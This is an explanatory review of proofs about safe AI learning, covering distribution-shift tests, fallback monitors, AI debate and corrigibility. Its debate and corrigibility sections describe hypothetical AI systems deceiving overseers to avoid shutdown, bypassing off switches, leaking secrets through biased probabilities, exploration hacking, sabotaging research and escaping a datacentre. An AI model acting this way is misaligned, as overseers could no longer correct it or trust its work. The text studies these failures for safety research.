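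The requirement doesn't limit how often a returned solution is bad, just as a bound on harm per run doesn't limit harm per useful result. If 1,000 hospitals train such an algorithm with δ at 5%, it could return nothing to 950 of them and a bad solution to the other 50. This would meet the requirement even though every returned solution is bad.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian form to language models. Their method trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit on average harm, then runs the safety test on held-out data. In 30 trials with a small model and δ at 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% limit, but these trials resampled the same data and so were not independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment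 never showed the method declining to return a model.

The theorem covers the average score from the learned harm model, which may misjudge some answers. It assumes that users' prompts keep the same distribution after release. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

### Learners that must accept familiar conditions

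In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) deal with both the changing conditions and the trivial solution. Their learner gets labelled examples from its training conditions and unlabelled examples from the conditions where people will use it. For example, a hospital might have X-rays from its old scanner with diagnoses, and X-rays from its new scanner without them. The learner either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h.

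Let D be the distribution of training inputs, D′ the distribution of inputs in use, and f the true rule that assigns labels. The learner must satisfy two conditions:

- **Soundness:** Pr[the learner accepts, and h(x) ≠ f(x) for more than a share ε of inputs x from D′] ≤ δ.
- **Completeness:** if D′ = D, then Pr[the learner accepts] ≥ 1 − δ.

The learner rarely accepts and outputs a poor classifier, and it nearly always accepts when nothing has changed. A learner that always rejects breaks the second condition, completeness, because it accepts with probability 0 when D′ = D. In the hospital example, completeness also limits the share of accepted classifiers that are bad, at least while conditions stay the same. With δ at 5%, the learner then accepts at least 95% of the time and accepts with a bad classifier at most 5% of the time, so at most 5/95 of the accepted classifiers, about 5.3%, are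 bad.

A simple case shows how a learner can check its accuracy without labels. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature, and in the training data it worked at 60 degrees and failed at 61. The learner can then classify every temperature correctly except those in between. If at most a share ε of the temperatures in use fall between 60 and 61, its error rate is at most ε and it can accept, even if all the other temperatures are far from those common in training. Klivans and colleagues use a version of this method for rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary in many dimensions.

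For more complicated rules, the learner compares the averages of the input coordinates, and of products of up to k coordinates, between training and use. If any of these averages differ too much, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data. The average squared difference between two polynomials depends only on such averages, so a polynomial that is close to the true rule in training will also be close in use. This requires that other polynomials enclose the rule tightly enough from above and below. The number of averages grows roughly as d^k, where d is the number of coordinates, so the method is slow when k is large.

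Providing the certificate can take much more computing time than learning alone. For monotone functions, where raising an input never lowers the output, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner meeting both of their conditions needs time exponential in d.

Their completeness condition is also narrow, since it lets a learner reject even a trivial change. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaced it with a stronger one for some kinds of rule. Their "universal" learners must accept every distribution in a wide class, including many quite unlike the training data. They also separated training from testing, so someone using a large pre-trained model could check it against new conditions without retraining it. A rejection still doesn't show how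 well the classifier would have done.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory from sorting inputs into classes to predicting numbers with neural networks. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, if the training inputs are bounded in size and meet a further technical condition. For more general networks, the bound on the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers, so the result is far from applying to today's language models.

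Unlabelled data can't reveal a change in the rule itself. If the machine part wears out and begins to fail at 50 degrees, the temperatures may look the same as before, and the learner will then accept them. The theory accounts for this with λ, the smallest total error that any single rule of the permitted kind could have across training and use. When λ isn't zero, the guaranteed error rises from ε to ε plus a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some such term is unavoidable. The guarantee still holds, but it may be too weak to be useful, and nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new conditions.

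### Fallbacks with a limit on risk

A system in use can get those labels by having people check some of its work. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build a monitor on this idea and write its safety constraint as an explicit "or":

U ≤ τ or fallback is engaged.

Here U is an upper bound on the system's recent error rate, and τ is the highest rate the operator will accept. The monitor takes a random sample of recent cases, obtains the correct answers and recalculates U. If U is above τ, the system falls back by abstaining or handing its cases to a person, and it may then retrain. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fallback is on at every time the recent error rate exceeds τ.

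With few labels, the fallback will also often be on when the error rate is below τ. If people check 100 cases and find two errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate at 95% confidence, and a bound that must hold at all times at once is higher still. An operator with τ at 10% would have to stop a system whose error rate may be 2%. The theorem has no counterpart to completeness, so a system that is always in fallback satisfies it. It also concerns cases the system has already decided, and any harm from those has already happened.

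Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, limit use of the fallback by looking for the policy that agrees as often as possible with an organisation's existing decision rule while keeping the probability of a serious loss at or below ε. The best policy scores each case by how much the fallback would reduce the risk, and switches to the fallback only when that score is above a threshold. Using n past cases with known outcomes, the procedure picks the highest threshold at which the number of serious losses, plus one, is at most ε(n + 1). For 1,000 cases and a limit of 2%, this allows 19 serious losses.

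If the fallback can never cause a serious loss, the expected risk is at most ε, provided new cases resemble the past ones. In an experiment on chest X-rays, the options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. The existing rule led to a serious loss in 4% of cases. Switching 6% of cases to further testing halved that rate. The average loss rose only from 0.53 to 0.63 points, whereas testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

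Further testing was a safe fallback in this experiment because needlessly testing a healthy patient counted as a loss of 6 points, and serious losses began at 7. With the threshold at 4 points instead, no option was always safe, and in that case the theorem allows the risk to exceed ε by an amount that shrinks as the number of past cases grows. In that version, which also used a different starting rule, the fallback led to a serious loss in 6% of cases. Switching 9% of cases to the fallback still reduced the risk from 18% to the 10% target.

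The method can also pass hard questions from a small language model to a larger one. The larger model got 23.4% of the questions wrong, and to reach an error rate of 25%, the method had to send it 78% of the questions. A fallback that often fails can't be reserved for rare cases when the target error rate is close to the fallback's own.

### When caution is enough

All these methods rely on data that somebody has already collected safely or can check afterwards. A learner that must learn by acting faces a harder problem, because one mistake may be irreparable. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study when the option to abstain is enough to solve this problem.

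In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on a typical input, which the theory places at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing.

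These proofs measure success by regret, the difference between the reward that the best choices would have earned and the reward the learner got. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. A learner that always abstains has linear regret whenever a fixed share of inputs would have rewarded it for answering or acting, so requiring sublinear regret also rules out this trivial solution.

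The paper's first theorem shows that some caution is necessary. If inputs are extreme enough that their average distance from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms always act in the first round because they begin by trying every action.

A second theorem describes a case where no learner can guarantee sublinear regret, however cautious it is. Suppose a task has T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin, so longer tasks have stranger inputs. Take L = 1 and T = 1,000. Given what the learner knows, committing might always earn 1, or it might lose 999 at that distance. If the learner never commits, it gives up a total of 1,000 in the first case, and if it commits even once, it loses 999 in the second.

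Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut prove that a cautious algorithm has sublinear regret whenever the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The algorithm abstains on inputs further than ln T from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. As T grows, this region expands to cover nearly all inputs.

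The bound on regret over T rounds has two parts. For inputs with n dimensions, the first part grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The second is T times the probability of an input outside the trusted region. Halving the first part's contribution per round takes 8 times as many rounds with one dimension and about 4,000 times as many with ten, so the result is mainly useful for problems with few dimensions.

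Sublinear regret does not rule out harm, because the algorithm learns where to abstain by making harmful mistakes inside the trusted region. The algorithm does limit the size of those mistakes. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the expected loss from a single commitment is at most about 14. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any finite loss becomes negligible in a long enough task, so no error in their model is irreparable for every task length T. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is not true for a car in the fast lane.

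### Asking for help

Every theory of safe learning needs an assumption to avoid what Liaw and Plaut call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions, one with an unlimited reward and the other with an unlimited loss, and can only guess which is which. A shield avoids the problem because its designer already knows which states are bad. Liaw and Plaut avoid it by assuming that similar inputs have similar results.

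Other researchers assume a safe action whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5 per step, the safe action costs 3, and no action can cost more than 103. The learner can then try an unknown action 2% of the time, since 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 103 = 5. This stays within the limit only because the limit applies to the average cost and the worst possible cost is known.

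A mentor can supply the missing information directly. In the example with two possible worlds, the learner would need to ask only once whether to commit at that distance, and could then follow the mentor's answer for all 1,000 rounds with no regret. Kosoy; Cohen and Hutter; and Plaut, Zhu and Russell are among those who have proved regret bounds for learners that can make irreversible mistakes but can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Asking the mentor is the fallback here, so limiting the number of questions limits the fallback rate.

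These proofs require a mentor who is competent and available in time. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have one, and a system may have to act safely by itself until help arrives. The learner must also recognise when it needs to ask. The learner in the proofs can do this by measuring how far an input is from familiar ones, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models can recognise when to ask.

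### A number for each branch

Learning-augmented algorithms use a prediction that may be wrong, and they give a guarantee for both branches without having to find out which one holds. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), defines two measures of their performance. Both use the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the highest it can be for any prediction.

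The standard example is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent or B to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent until the total rent would reach B and then buy, which never costs more than twice the minimum. With a prediction, the skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. If the predicted season is at least B days, the skier buys at the start of day λB, and otherwise at the start of day B/λ.

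With B = 100 and λ = 0.5, that means day 50 or day 200:

| Predicted season | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

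The skier pays at most 1.5 times the minimum if the prediction is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. In general, the two ratios are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction, which lowers the first ratio and raises the second. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.1 and 11. When B is large, no deterministic rule can improve one ratio without worsening the other.

The skier can use these numbers to decide whether to use the prediction. Ignoring it guarantees a ratio of 2, so using it with λ = 0.5 guarantees a better average only if the prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time (1.5 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 2). A slightly wrong prediction also does less damage than the worst case. If it is off by 10 days and the lowest possible cost is 100, the bound is 1.7.

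A robust algorithm limits the cost of a wrong prediction. The ski rule does this because the skier eventually buys. Some algorithms that follow a prediction completely have no such limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing at random between one of these and a robust algorithm doesn't help, because any fixed chance of an unlimited cost makes the expected cost unlimited.

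## Proofs about debate between AI systems

The learners in the last section decline to answer when they have too little evidence that an answer is safe. In AI debate, a second AI system instead looks for mistakes in the first system's answer. Researchers intend debate for answers that no person could check in full, such as a large program or a long calculation. They want to guarantee that either the answer is right or the second system can lead a weak judge to a flaw that the judge can check.

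### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose an AI system, the defender, claims that a company's 1,048,576 payments last year came to £80,000,100. The true total is £80,000,000, because the defender got one addition wrong. The judge has no time to add up a million numbers. A second system, the challenger, has added them up and disputes the claim. The debate goes like this:

1. The defender states the running total after the first half of the payments.
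2. If the challenger agrees with that figure, the dispute moves to the second half. If not, it moves to the first half.
3. They do the same with the half that remains, and so on. After 20 rounds, one payment is left.
4. By now the defender has stated a running total of £31,205,400 before this payment and £31,205,750 after it. The judge looks up the payment, finds that it was £250, and rules for the challenger.

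If the claim is false, a challenger that knows the right figures can always win. At every stage, the disputed stretch starts with a right figure and ends with a wrong one, so the same must be true of one of its halves, and the challenger can pick that half. If the claim is true, the defender can give the correct figure every time, and the last addition will be right whichever halves the challenger picks. The judge has to check only one of the million additions the challenger has to do.

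*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The challenger claims that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces through the function, and the challenger disputes a single call to a software library. The judge may then only have to look up which version of the library is in use.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. In their version, the defender writes down every intermediate result at once and the challenger points to one of them. For a computation with 2^20 elementary logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the disputed result, then the result itself and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. A computation a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits. No protocol can do much better, because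 if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These figures cover only reading, and a person may need much longer to understand one disputed step in an experiment than to read it.

### What the debaters must be able to compute

The same halving works for computations far too long for anyone to carry out, since 100 rounds narrow 2^100 steps down to one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But a debater has to know the state of the computation halfway through those 2^100 steps, and the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update*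 (2020).

A theorem in complexity theory shows that a judge can settle the same problems without a debate, by questioning one untrusted system. To do this, the judge has to rewrite the problem as equations and ask about values that mean nothing in the original question. For example, each statement in a logical formula is true (1) or false (0), but the judge might have to ask what happens when a statement has the value 7. That question has no answer if one of the steps is a person's judgement of whether a contract is fair, so the method doesn't work for such problems.

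In complexity theory, a proof relativises if it still works when everyone can consult a black box that nobody can look inside. People are black boxes in this sense, so a proof about human judges should normally relativise. The theorem about debate relativises because the debaters only ask the judge ordinary questions, but the theorem about one system doesn't. Relativising allows for the limits of human understanding but not for the debaters' limits, so it isn't enough by itself.

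Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the debaters' limits with doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about this work, gives the two main results: the number of questions put to a person stays constant however long the computation is, and the debater arguing for the truth needs only a limited number of steps, even if its opponent can take far more.

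A constant number of questions can still be large. When human judgements vary, the judge has to estimate how often people would say yes to the disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a version of the protocol in which the number of opinions needed depends on K, a limit on how strongly small changes in these judgements can affect the final result. With K = 1, the formula requires about 20 million opinions on one step. Much of that number comes from loose bounds in the proof, but estimating a probability to within a tenth of a percentage point still takes more than a million opinions. In practice, these opinions would have to come from a model trained to imitate people.

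Doubly-efficient debate also requires the defender to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a program, that means documenting how and why each piece of code works. The original form of debate let the defender expand only the part in dispute. This took much less work but turned out to have a serious weakness.

### Obfuscated arguments

A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose the defender claims that such a number is prime. The defender divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the challenger can't tell which without finding a factor. If the challenger guesses, the defender splits the chosen range in two and makes the same claim about each half.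 The challenger would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

Here the claim is false and the opponent can't expose it, so both branches of the guarantee fail. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It doesn't arise in doubly-efficient debate, where the defender would have to write out a check of every possible factor and can't.

Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are two arguments of 1,000 steps each, one sound and the other with a single flawed step that neither debater can locate. An honest challenger of the flawed argument can say only that one step is wrong and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the flawed one, but a dishonest challenger can say the same about the sound argument. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will almost certainly be correct. Since the judge can't tell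 the arguments apart, trusting an argument until someone identifies a flaw means accepting the false claim, and withholding that trust means rejecting the true one.

Barnes and Christiano thought judges might learn to distrust the factoring argument in particular, and used it only as a simple illustration. But in debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build arguments of this kind that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the subclaim, then repeats this with others. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is about one in a thousand, assuming they are independent. The debater then almost certainly has a false premise to build on, and doesn't need to know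 which one it is.

They concluded that debate could support only arguments in which a random search would find any flaw. An argument meets this condition if it is short enough to check, or if it fails only when many of its parts are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns this idea of robustness into a theorem. The protocol no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger, now called the estimator, only has to give probabilities, and the defender, called the prover, has to find a mistake in them. A debate has d levels, with q subclaims at each, and goes as follows:

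1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right. It then lists q subclaims that together settle the question.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
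4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the original question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
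6. After d levels, the human judge rules on the last subclaim, and the protocol scores the estimator's probability against the ruling.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose a false claim rests on 12 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator reflects this uncertainty by giving each subclaim an 11/12 chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 11/12 is too low, it gains 1/12 when the subclaim is true and loses 11/12 when it is false. Its average gain is 11/12 × 1/12 − 1/12 × 11/12 = 0, so the prover no longer benefits from the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

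A prover with a true claim must still be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose eight of 12 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 12 did. Overturning any two of the eight would leave six out of 12, which is not a majority. If someone picks the two at random, each of the eight studies has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with 12 steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate the proof. If someone picks that step at random, each step has a 1/12 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 12.

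| Argument with 12 subclaims | Errors that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of 12 studies favour the drug | Any 2 of the 8 | 4 | 64 |
| Proof in which every step is essential | Any 1 of the 12 | 12 | 1,728 |

The last column shows roughly how many three-level debates it takes to get a useful training signal. For the proof, this equals the number of bottom-level subclaims, 12³, so debate saves nothing over checking them all.

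The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small error.

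Someone can therefore judge whether training has worked by looking at the prover's average payoff. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If the prover is right 60% of the time, a good enough estimator limits its average payoff to about 0.0023 plus η.

These margins are small, and the theorem about training requires even smaller ones. It states that if both sides play almost as well as possible, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions. For that fraction to be below 5% in this example, both sides must be within about 1/25,600 of their best payoffs. The prover must also have a stable argument, and know the answer to every subclaim, on all but about one question in 25,600.

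The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q). This term is 64 with q = 2 subclaims per level and about 69 billion with q = 12, so the 12-part examples here show how stability works but would be impractical as debates. The savings depend on ρ being much smaller than q, so the rapid growth of this term with q limits them.

The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers, now coauthors, found and corrected the error.

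### True claims that the protocol rejects

The price of soundness is that the protocol also rejects true claims if the prover has only unstable arguments for them. Suppose a true claim depends on 12 essential subclaims, each of those on 12 more, and so on for three levels, with the stakes set for ρ = 4. The estimator can profit by lying:

1. It begins by saying that the claim is certainly false. The prover misses the initial reward of 1/256.
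2. It says that exactly one of the 12 subclaims is false, without saying which. This is consistent with its first answer, so on average it loses nothing.
3. It spreads the doubt over the next 12 subclaims, and then over 12 more. By the bottom level, it gives the disputed subclaim a 1,727/1,728 chance of being true.
4. The judge rules that the subclaim is true, and the estimator loses 1/1,728.

The estimator has avoided a loss of 1/256 by accepting a loss of 1/1,728. At each level, its lie shrank by a factor of 12, while the stakes rose by a factor of only four. If the argument had been 4-stable, the lie could have shrunk by a factor of at most four per level, and the higher stakes would have cancelled that out.

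An honest prover in this position earns 1/1,728 on average. A prover defending a false claim with one hidden flaw among the 1,728 bottom subclaims averages zero against the same estimates. This difference is too small to be much use, and accepting the honest argument would mean accepting many dishonest ones. Raising the stakes to suit ρ = 12 would make lying unprofitable but would remove the savings.

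How much this matters depends on the subject. Conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science, can be quite stable. Mathematical proofs usually aren't, and neither are programs that one wrong line can break. A prover can sometimes make a conclusion more stable by adding evidence, such as several tests of the same program behaviour. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also suggests having AI systems write the mathematical parts of an argument as formal proofs for a computer to check, and using debate for the rest. But no one has shown that all important questions can be divided this way.

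A rejection is a safe failure only if people treat it as "no answer". If they reject a correct warning that a program is dangerous and conclude that the program is safe, the failure is harmful. The prover always says yes or no, so the protocol never outputs "no answer" for a particular question. The sign of failure is a low average payoff over many questions, and someone has to watch that average and decide when to stop relying on the answers.

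### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some choice over how they reach it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can show that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which was not part of the question. The debater wins and the judge reaches the right answer about the bridge, but the judge may also have formed an opinion about who is to blame.

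The paper proves that this can happen in doubly-efficient debate, because the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities that the first debater states. The debater can shift every probability slightly up to send one signal, or slightly down to send another. With K = 1, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely affect the debater's chance of winning. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the total revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the whole secret is revealed. With shifts of about 0.04 percentage points, a debate of a few million steps can reveal a substantial part of a one-bit secret.

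The proposed remedy lets the opponent also object to a consistent bias over many steps. Averaging over a window of 256 steps catches shifts of the size just described, and catching shifts a tenth as large takes a window 100 times longer. In the theorem, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more work from the judge. The result also covers only signals sent by shifting probabilities, and a debater can instead signal by choosing which true facts to mention, as in the bridge example.

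### From the theorem to a trained model

Theorems about debate are about players that choose nearly the best strategy, so a developer who relies on one has to show that a trained model also plays nearly that well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would take, using prover-estimator debate as the example. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

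The argument requires training to bring both debaters close to their best possible play. When more training stops improving the results, the debaters have settled on some strategy, but a better one may exist. A model might avoid trying a strategy because it would earn a high reward and training would then reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that exploration hacking has not occurred. Such a check is also necessary for judging success by the prover's payoff, because a prover can earn a high payoff against an estimator that isn't doing its best.

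Next, the best play must produce correct answers. Random mistakes by the judge should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because debaters can learn to exploit them. Developers could measure systematic mistakes in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but judges may err differently elsewhere. If a model stands in for the human judge, its judgments must match what people would say. A debater might also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks right but the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano's rules guard against this by letting an opponent question saved copies of the debater, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence about stability blank.

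The model must then stay honest in use, when it faces tasks unlike those in training. In the sketch, the developers keep training it through debates about its actual work. This corrects errors only after they happen, so it is acceptable only if a few errors can't do serious harm.

The last requirement is that occasional errors are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be and ask how many the agent would need for successful sabotage. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten errors, which may be fine if sabotage requires 50. But the theorem limits only the average error rate, so the errors could be concentrated in a few runs. The sketch also requires the finished paper to pass several debates before anyone uses it. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs,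 though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, because they tend to justify a system after it has been built, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch covers the period of use, but it works through only one of the three dangers it identifies, leaving out malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that its requirement that errors be tolerable probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

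## Proofs about corrigibility and the limits of detection

Debate checks a system's answers. A developer may also want to claim that the system as a whole is corrigible or that tests will show it is not. Either a proof of corrigibility or a test that never missed an incorrigible model would be enough to establish this claim. Nobody has either for a large trained model, but theorists have learned a lot about what each would require.

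### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. Their agent maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The programmers have written down a first attempt at the score they want, and it may contain mistakes. A corrigible agent has to meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
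2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the task the programmers gave it.

Without the fifth condition, an agent that never did anything would qualify.

An obvious approach is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose the finished task scores 10, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up one point of its task score, the agent can lower that chance to 10% by deceiving them, or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Its expected scores are:

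| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With 4 points for shutting down, the agent does best by deceiving the programmers. With 20, it does best by alarming them, perhaps by causing harm on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that the first problem arises whenever the points are low enough, and the second whenever they are high enough. If the agent lost nothing by manipulating the programmers, only a score of exactly 10 would remove both incentives.

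An agent balanced in this way is indifferent to the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that it therefore has no incentive to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid building agents that ignore the button. Programmers could add penalties for deception, but Soares and colleagues expect a capable agent would then look for ways to influence people that the penalty doesn't cover. They knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

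### The off-switch game

An agent might leave its off switch alone if it could learn something useful from the human's decision whether to press it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human decide whether to press the switch.

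Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always knows which case it is, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average because the human stops the bad action, so the robot defers.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the human presses the switch by mistake 20% of the time. Deferring is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch.

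When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot gains from deferring exactly when it expects the human to make fewer mistakes than it would make by acting. A robot that puts its own chance of error at 40% will defer to a fairly unreliable human, while one that puts it at 1% will defer only to a human who is right more than 99% of the time. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot will also bypass the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch to work.

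Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of actions the robot can choose from grows. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself.

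*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates what people want from the signals they send. If the human is less than fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The second example shows why uncertainty may not be enough, because the human also has to be reliable.

### Five ranked utilities

In the off-switch game, deference depends on what the robot believes about the human. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* removes this dependence by rewarding deference directly. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights far enough apart that a less important utility can never outweigh a more important one. The weights in this example satisfy the theorem's conditions if the caution score is always either 0 or −1:

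| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if the agent leaves other possible goals as achievable as before, otherwise −1 | 3 |
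| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

An agent that waits gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has a large impact and fails at the task. An agent that acts without approval gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the agent should always wait. Similar sums show that an agent that waits should also tell the truth and avoid side effects. The one-step theorem generalizes this argument to show that, however the human behaves, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, minimizes its impact and, within those limits, pursues the task.

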